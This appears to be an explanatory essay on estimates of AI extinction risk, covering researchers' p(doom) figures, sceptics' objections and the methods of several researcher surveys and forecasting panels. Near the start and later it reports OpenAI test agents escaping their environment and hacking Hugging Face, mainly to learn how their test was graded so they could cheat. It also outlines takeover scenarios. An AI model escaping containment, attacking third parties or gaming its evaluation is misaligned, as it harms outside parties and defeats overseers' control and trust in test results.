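Irving and Christiano gave the same number for different things. Christiano's forecast is conditional, and he hopes the world will be more careful than his condition assumes. His number is also for a takeover, which some people might survive. He bases his concern partly on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In his view, the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

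Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates differ more than they seem to. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total over three decades would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³), which is above Hinton's range. Both estimates can be right only if most of the risk falls in the next ten years. But Hinton says he isn't predicting anything, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

A list like this also leaves out most people who see little danger, because few of them announce a p(doom) of zero. It can't include people like Wolfe, who don't have a number.

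### What the sceptics object to

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them in signing the 2023 statement. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. In a 2019 *Scientific American* article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans evolved that drive because it helped our ancestors survive, and AI, which has no such history, would not develop it just by becoming more intelligent. LeCun has also long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they do not understand the physical world.

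Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers extinction the most likely outcome, and his argument doesn't depend on AI having a drive to dominate. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story reprinted by Scripps News, he argues that resources are useful for almost any goal, so an escaped AI indifferent to people would make the world unlivable for us. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can reliably choose an AI's goals. LeCun thinks they can build in objectives and guardrails, while Hubinger says nobody yet has a plan for doing this with superintelligence.

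Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to this kind of claim. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. Hubinger's estimate does poorly by that standard. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't prove him wrong, because a risk somewhat above 10% still makes survival the more likely outcome, and nobody would be left to check the estimate if everyone had died.

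Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts most of this but points out that forecasts of a war with China and theories of nuclear deterrence fail the same test. That is a fair reply to anyone who would dismiss the subject altogether, but it doesn't add support for the 10%. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests the more practical standard that anyone making a credible forecast should state their assumptions and explain which observations would change it. In his post, Hubinger gave the missing plan as a reason for worry but did not say what would lower his estimate.

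Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes an existential question that scientists could settle. In 1942, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, so the fire could not sustain itself. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, which is as much a problem for people who claim to know that the risk is negligible as for those who claim to know that it is 10%.

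Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one of the most popular scenarios, an engineered plague. He told CNN that a lethal design is only a start, because the temperature, the order of the steps and the environment all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the process. If this were easy, he argues, designing drugs would be easy too. He adds that we rarely see chemical weapons, even though blueprints are freely available online, because laws and policing control the materials.

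Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI would not need hands, because people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and a much smarter system could trick someone into building and releasing a virus. An AI that did this would not need its own laboratory, but the virus would still have to work and spread to everyone. The 16 AI-designed viruses that Walsh described show that some designs work, but they infect bacteria, not people.

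Soares' broader answer is that a superintelligence would find methods we can't imagine, which Xing calls "handwaving". You can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat you, so the lack of a specific scenario doesn't refute the warning. But you are sure because grandmasters have beaten amateurs countless times, and superintelligence has no such record. Coxon has conceded that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*.

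### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns its AI could end the world is also claiming that the AI is very powerful. IBTimes UK reports in *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) that Burry, an investor, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fear to build hype before they sell shares to the public. Gulf News quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, calling the arguments for existential risk "sci-fi" and saying they help the companies recruit certain types of people.

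Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues are simply scared. Saying so costs nothing, and Zeteo's writers asked whether staff would really give up their shares once they were worth billions. Resigning is more convincing because it usually costs money. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Turner is a weaker example because he left DeepMind over a Pentagon contract. Mary Phuong, who still works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that viewers should distrust what she says because the lab pays her.

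These replies are fairly persuasive against Burry, but they don't address Guerrero-Saade's point. If talk of doom attracts people who already believe in it, a company will fill up with sincere employees, but their agreement will be little evidence that they are right.

David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, says he was sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers when he arrived in 2023. He resigned in 2026, no longer able to rule out the arguments for catastrophe. Recruitment of believers can't explain his change of mind, but Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* suggests that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. An outsider can't easily tell whether he learned something inside OpenAI or just got used to how people there think.

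### Nobody counts the people who declined

Signatures and interviews are good evidence that some informed people hold a view. A dozen named researchers are enough to show that some people who build AI take the risk of extinction seriously. But as with the Australian letters, readers can't tell how common the view is without a count of those who declined to sign or be interviewed.

Palisade acknowledges that the people it interviewed are not a representative sample. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that the organisation approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had by then published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Of those 12 interviewees, only Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's founder, had worked at Anthropic. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier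 interview series, similarly warns that everyone interviewed already accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk.

Palisade's twelve interviews reveal little about what other employees at AI companies think. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. If only 1% of them feared extinction, there would still be at least 110 people to interview, nine times as many as Palisade needed. If 60% did, there would be at least 6,600, but the videos could look the same.

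*Pacing the Frontier* has far more names, but it also doesn't show what people who didn't sign think. Even if all 1,171 signatories worked at those four companies, which they don't, they would be at most about 11% of the staff. The rest would include people who disagreed, people who worried about their careers and people who never saw the statement, in unknown proportions. The same estimate puts the number of safety staff at 373, which three of the companies call too low. At face value, that figure suggests that most of the signatories had other jobs, so support for the statement probably extends well beyond the safety teams. A survey can do better by inviting everyone on a list and counting those who don't reply, as AI Impacts did in its survey of published researchers, which most recently gave a median of 10%.

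## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking people who publish research on AI what they expect from it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, she explains that she collects such uncertain guesses because people often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true. Unlike a signed statement, the survey also reaches researchers who never volunteered an opinion.

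### How a researcher ends up in the survey

In 2016 and 2022, the team invited researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). One paper in the previous year is enough to qualify, so invitees need not be prominent or have thought about extinction. Many respondents are early in their careers. The median respondent to the first round had spent six years in the field, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

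For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those who had published at the six venues in 2022, and put them in random order. It offered payment to the first 1,003 and none to the next 1,003, then compared how many in each group replied. After that test it offered everyone $50, which they could take as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity.

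The money is meant to attract people who don't care much about the subject. For the same reason, the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people the team reached answered at least one question in 2023, and about 10% replied in 2024.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at an event at Harvard University answered a version of the survey's main extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023. The wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an event on the subject.

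Each respondent is randomly assigned some of the questions in a long questionnaire. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a question with only 300 answers was shown to few people rather than refused by thousands. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Random assignment also lets the team compare different versions of the same question. Randomly assigned groups of several hundred people should have nearly the same mix of opinions, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

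### The questions about extinction

Nearly every respondent gets two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In the earlier one, respondents assume "that HLMI will at some point exist" and say "how positive or negative" they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answer by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes. In 2023, 2,704 people answered this question.

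| Outcome of HLMI | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100% but the medians add up to only 75%. This is because each median is the middle of a separate list of answers, and the middles of five lists need not add up to 100%.

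The other question comes at the end of the survey, and each respondent sees one of three randomly assigned versions. All three begin "What probability do you put on", name a cause, and continue "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Cause | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | 5% | 16.2% |
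| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 19.4% |
| With a deadline | "future AI advances", with "within the next 100 years" at the end of the question | 5% | 14.4% |

About half the respondents saw the general version, and about a quarter saw each of the others. Those who saw the loss-of-control version gave the highest answers, even though it covers only one of the ways AI advances could end badly. Each person answered only one version, so no individual was inconsistent.

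All three versions count disempowerment together with extinction. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% and permanent loss of human control without extinction at 9% will answer 10%, and so will one who puts extinction at 10% and loss of control without extinction at zero. Reporting the result as a 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates what respondents said.

In 2023, the "extremely bad" outcome and the general extinction question had the same median, but their means were 9% and 16.2% respectively. The format may be responsible. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including "extremely bad", so they could see that a high number for one left less for the other four. For the extinction question, they only filled in a single blank. Comparing one question's mean in one year with the other's in another year would be a mistake.

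### From 2016 to 2023

The table gives the main results of all four rounds. A dash marks a figure that was not among a round's headline results.

| Round | Respondents | "Extremely bad" outcome, median | General extinction question, median | General extinction question, mean | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | – | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
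| December 2024 | 1,580 | – | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

Each date in the last column is the year by which the respondents' average forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance of HLMI by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points (a gamma distribution, which can have a long tail of late dates) and then averages the curves. If three researchers gave HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of existing by 2047, the average would be 50% and the table would show 2047, although only one of the three would have chosen that year as their own 50% date.

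The question is also about what will be possible, not what companies will adopt, and the team tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. When the team asks about automating every occupation instead of every task, the predicted dates are decades later.

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* first gave it as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk, put the date 13 years earlier.

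Forecasts for specific abilities moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. It is hard to see how AI could be one year closer to doing the typical task but 13 years closer to doing all tasks. Perhaps respondents have a fairly firm idea of when AI will do something concrete, such as folding laundry, and a much looser idea of when it will do everything. In that case, the HLMI date would change more with the mood in the field.

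The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in all three rounds, even when respondents expected HLMI much sooner. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent also gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI, and a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in that time.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, gives a median of 2%, rather than 5%, for a similar but not identical question. Eleven percent of respondents to that survey assigned all of their probability to good outcomes. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median for an outcome that is bad on balance rose from 10% in 2016 to 15% in 2023, even though the 5% median did not change.

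### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in the same weeks as the resignations and warnings at the leading companies. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the previous round.

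Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports the numbers in full. The team invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. Removing those invited by mistake left 1,580. On the general extinction question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 1,489 people answered and the mean was 18.2%. Of these, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania reports the same median and number of answers.

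The expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the two surveys. The other 19 reflect earlier expected dates, either because researchers changed their minds or because new people were surveyed.

Researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 10%. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, reports that a quarter were at or below 1%, a quarter were at or above 25%, and some were as high as 100%. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust.

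That is a little too strong. About three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%. One of Hanania's readers argued in the comments that policy should be much the same at 2% as at 17%, because both figures are far too high. Another noted that some of the low forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict the technology. If so, using those forecasts to argue against restrictions would be circular.

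AI Impacts also considers whether people unused to probabilities write "5%" when they mean something more like 0.01%. Some respondents may well have done this. But a quarter of them gave 1% or less in 2024, so people did consider small numbers, and this mistake is unlikely to explain answers of 25% or more.

### Whether the median really doubled

The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10% in 14 months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried.

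The difference arises because respondents tend to choose round numbers. Every median in the 2023 tables above is a multiple of five, which would be unlikely if answers were spread evenly over values such as 6%, 7% and 8%. When answers cluster on a few values, the median stays at one of them until enough people change their answers, then jumps to the next. If 51 of 101 researchers answer 5% and the other 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by about 0.05 percentage points.

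The real survey may have been close to such a tipping point in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The top figure must belong to the loss-of-control version, the only one with a median of 10%. The general version's share was therefore between 37.8% and 50%. In 2024 the share for all three versions together was 51%. If the general version was close to that, its share grew by between 1 and 13 percentage points. Any increase in that range would have been enough to double the median.

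Chance could also have contributed to the rise in the mean. Quartiles of 1% and 25% and a mean of 18% suggest that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If about half of the 1,489 people saw the general version, as in 2023, the means of two random samples would differ by 2.1 points or more about one time in twenty, even if the field's views had not changed. This calculation does not account for changes in who was on the list or who chose to reply.

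The mean across the three versions in 2023, weighted by the number of people who answered each, was about 16.5%, compared with 18.2% in 2024. If each version had the same share of respondents in 2024, the other two versions (loss of control and deadline) together rose by roughly one point, though one could have risen a good deal while the other fell.

Answers to other questions don't suggest a sudden change in researchers' views either. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion. In 2024, the figures were 83% and 77%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only from 70% to 72%.

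Researchers probably became slightly more worried between the two rounds. By the same reasoning, worry could have grown or shrunk by several points during the years when the median stayed at 5%.

### Hopes and fears in the same answers

In its summary of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts notes that there were few confident optimists or pessimists. Although 68.3% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

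Of all respondents, 68.3% expected AI to turn out well on balance, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. They made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of the 57.8% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. On average, respondents gave an extremely good outcome a 23% chance and an extremely bad one 9%. The two good outcomes together got 52%, and the two bad ones 27%.

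Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. When the team asked in 2023 which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. In 2024, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share choosing "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%, but the total for slower progress hardly changed, so the shift came mostly from the milder option.

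Researchers also distinguish between taking a problem seriously and prioritizing it. The 2023 team showed some of them computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument that a capable system with an imperfectly specified goal would gather resources and keep itself running.

Of the 1,322 who gave a view, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said it was not real or not important. But when asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable and 30% said less. A person can believe AI might end in disaster and still think work on preventing it can wait, perhaps because dangerous systems seem far off.

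### What respondents had not yet seen

The dangerous systems may arrive sooner than respondents thought. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. As Toby Walsh pointed out, AI had solved one of the seven by September 2026, less than three years after the survey. Respondents did allow some chance of an early success, so one case does not prove the whole forecast wrong, but this one came about 24 years before the forecast's midpoint.

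Researchers in the same round gave a median estimate of 22 years until AI could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. In that round, 299 researchers also assessed the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, it could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely to be right and 47% thought it unlikely.

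The answers from December 2024 predate all the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Researchers would almost certainly give earlier dates for HLMI today. Their answers about extinction are harder to predict, because the median for an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2022 and 2023, even though the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier.

Events since then bear more directly on loss of control. According to SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to find out how their test was graded so that they could cheat. A researcher answering in 2024 could still regard such behaviour as speculative. The survey probably also underrepresents the people who work most closely with these systems, since Portfolio reports that the leading companies are publishing less and less at the six venues from which it draws its invitation list.

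## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

A University College London team that studies how science and society affect each other thinks it is a mistake to ask researchers for the probability of extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and argues that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. It also points out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The paper has a standpoint too, since it calls such risks speculative and offers its results as a corrective to the attention they get.

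The team found its researchers through arXiv, a website where papers are posted, often before peer review. It emailed a random sample of 99,516 researchers whose papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing were posted there between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. The final dataset, from June and July 2024, has 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

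This method reaches some people whom a list of conference authors would miss, such as scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States and 8% in China, but the questionnaire was only in English.

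### Benefits and risks

Most of the questions offered a fixed set of answers. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% of researchers said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because their respondents came from all over the world.

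The two groups agreed much more about harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and a loss of social contact among researchers.

Researchers can view AI favourably overall and still have serious worries about it. The UCL paper cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Respondents to the UCL survey thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to the first report on it, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

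### How hand coding produces the 3.4%

The team also asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and received 3,718 replies. To count the replies, the team had to sort them into topics, or "codes". Software that groups similar texts did not help, so one researcher read a tenth of the replies and drew up 65 codes, which the team discussed and revised into a final list of 51. Each reply could get up to three codes.

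Karanam, who did most of the coding, says the team's judgement shaped the categories but thinks people notice distinctions a program would miss. The paper does not report how often two people coding the same reply would have agreed.

The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 people. Four other codes cover related concerns.

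| Code | Share of replies | What it covers | A sample reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control | People leave high-stakes decisions to AI that may not be "aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Disastrous or permanent damage done by advanced AI | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The arrival of AI that is superintelligent or has feelings | Artificial general intelligence is "the most interesting one" |
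| Safety | 1.6% | Worries about safety that give no details | Artificial general intelligence is coming and "we are not ready" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Automation that takes away people's agency or sense of purpose | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable and independent |

The five shares add up to 12%, but the share of people who gave such a reply is smaller if some replies have more than one of these codes. Some replies certainly have more than one code from the full list, because its shares add up to about 137%.

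In the paper, the codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, but nearly 25% of replies had at least one of them, because some replies had more than one. If the five codes in the table overlap to the same degree, roughly 11% of replies had at least one of the five.

That 11% is a generous count of people who fear an existential catastrophe. The sample reply under "advanced AI" sounds more curious than frightened, and someone who wants AI to match human values may be thinking of software that screens job applicants. But a researcher who most fears a terrorist with an engineered virus would probably be counted under malicious use, even though such an attack is one of the routes to extinction.

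The ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the topics. If the five codes had been a single topic, they might have come first, just ahead of malicious use. But it would be equally reasonable to merge malicious use with misuse, which the team defines as incorrect or inappropriate use. In the team's sample reply for misuse, the respondent worries about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds malicious, and Karanam notes that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant. With both sets of codes merged, worry about how people use AI still ranks first, at nearly 25%, compared with about 11% for the five codes.

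### What a greatest worry can show

Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are more "plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. The replies support this well as a description of what comes to researchers' minds first. No topic reached 11%, and most of the common ones concern things AI already does or people already do with it.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and say that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. This is harder to reconcile with another of their results. 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The team gave no definition or date, so respondents may have meant something far off or less dramatic, but many evidently expect more than today's chatbots.

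Of those who think AGI is inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Tech Brew (2025) reports that believers in AGI were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. People who expect more powerful AI seem to expect both more benefit and more harm from it, though the great majority of them named a worry other than existential risk or alignment.

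The 3.4% also doesn't contradict the median of 10% that AI Impacts found five months later, because naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". There may be good reasons for that, but a list of greatest worries doesn't provide them, because it doesn't show how likely each harm is, how bad it would be or whether anyone can prevent it. The recommendation also treats attention to current harms and attention to future risks as alternatives, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that hearing about extinction makes the public less concerned about immediate harms.

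The UCL paper cautions that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative, and that respondents will have understood the questions differently. Press coverage has been less careful. *Nature* used the 3% figure in an April 2026 article on warnings of doom, and the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) leaves out the word "most". A reader who sees only that headline will think 97% of researchers are unworried, but nobody measured how many are.

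### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. The poll is far smaller than the UCL survey, but it is more than two years newer, and Cybernews asked directly about large-scale danger.

*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn about AI's greatest risk"), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives the fullest account.

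| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What should happen to the development of the most advanced AI? | Slow it down 39.2%, pause it temporarily 15.7%, keep the current pace 25.5% |
| Is it plausible that AI able to improve itself will be a major risk to humanity within five years? | Very 30.4%, somewhat 33.3%, not at all 7.8% |
| What will AI's long-term effect on humanity be? | Very or fairly good 48.5%, somewhat bad 19.4%, extremely bad 9.7% |
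| What is the greatest risk over the next ten years? | Misuse by people 37.9%, effects on the economy and institutions 28.2%, misaligned AI 20.4% |

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers polled favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The share was 54.9%. For a random sample of this size, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%, so the poll can't establish that most researchers hold this view.

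The Cybernews survey shows more support for slowing down than the AI Impacts surveys did. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is* notes that a year earlier, those who chose "much faster" outnumbered those who chose "much slower" by three to one. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of about 20 points between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. Researchers may well have become more cautious, but the questions also differed. AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen and offered a pause as one of the answers.

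The 30.4% who find a major risk from self-improving AI very plausible are about 31 people. "Very plausible" does not specify a probability, and a "major risk to humanity" need not mean extinction. It is also unclear whether respondents were meant to assume that such AI will exist. *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?"), in the French business magazine Alliancy, describes the risk as one that arises if AI becomes able to improve itself.

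That assumption matters because the respondents disagreed about whether AI can already speed up its own development with little human help. In Playtech's account, 26.2% said it can, while 35% thought this was between three and 25 years away. Someone who expects it in 20 years could rate the danger as very plausible under that assumption but not at all plausible otherwise.

Of the 103 people polled, about 65 found the risk from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible, and 50 expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. At least a dozen must therefore have held both views.

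Alliancy also reports that more than four in ten respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher. These results are too close to show any change, given the size of the Cybernews poll and the different wording.

The answers about the greatest risk differ much more from UCL's. Misaligned AI got 20.4% in the Cybernews survey, while alignment and control got 4.0% in UCL's. Some of the increase may reflect two years of more capable AI and more incidents. But Cybernews listed misalignment among a few broad options, whereas UCL's respondents had to think of it themselves, and the team then sorted their replies into dozens of codes. Misuse by people came first in both surveys.

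Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many researchers Cybernews invited or how it found them. Playtech notes that the poll doesn't represent a consensus of the whole scientific community, and that 43.7% of respondents were from Europe. The timing may also have affected the results, because Cybernews ran the poll about a month after Coxon's resignation, when researchers with strong views for or against the extinction warnings had more reason than usual to reply.

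## Forecasting panels of experts and superforecasters

Nobody can mark an answer such as "very plausible" right or wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran into this problem when he studied experts' predictions, as Harford recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). He solved it by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Organisers of forecasting panels follow his approach. They define an event in advance, ask for probabilities and written reasons, let participants revise their answers, and score the forecasts once the outcome is clear.

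We can't usefully test forecasts of extinction by waiting to see what happens, so the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, mixes questions about 2100 with questions that will have an answer within a few years. If the people who did best on the short-term questions also tended to agree about 2100, their view would deserve extra weight. Harford adds that we can observe smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion-pound loss, and perhaps learn something from them about larger risks.

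### The tournament of 2022

The institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, about 80 were experts on threats to humanity, including 32 on AI, and the rest were superforecasters. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams of 16, where they commented on each other's forecasts and voted on which comments were most informative. The best comments won $1,000 prizes. Later the organisers mixed experts and superforecasters in the same teams. Each team wrote a website explaining its forecasts, read another team's website and updated its views.

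The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* and the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts are AI specialists in the first two rows and specialists in all the threats in the last two. A catastrophe again means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

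| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was only about twice as high. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Most of their disagreement about AI was over whether it will cause a catastrophe at all. As a rough guide, dividing each group's median for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe suggests that experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth.

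People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A person's estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, independent of what they know about AI.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though they were offered money for persuading others. Several offered explanations in the comments under the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. Others blamed the format of written comment threads or people's loyalty to their own team. About half of the experts dropped out. These problems make it less informative that so few people changed their minds, since the arguments on both sides could have been unconvincing or people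 could have hardly taken them in.

The institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, as a substitute for scoring the forecasts themselves, which can't be done until 2100. Those who predicted their peers best gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. That is some evidence for the lower estimates, though people with typical views may also find it easier to guess what others think.

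### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

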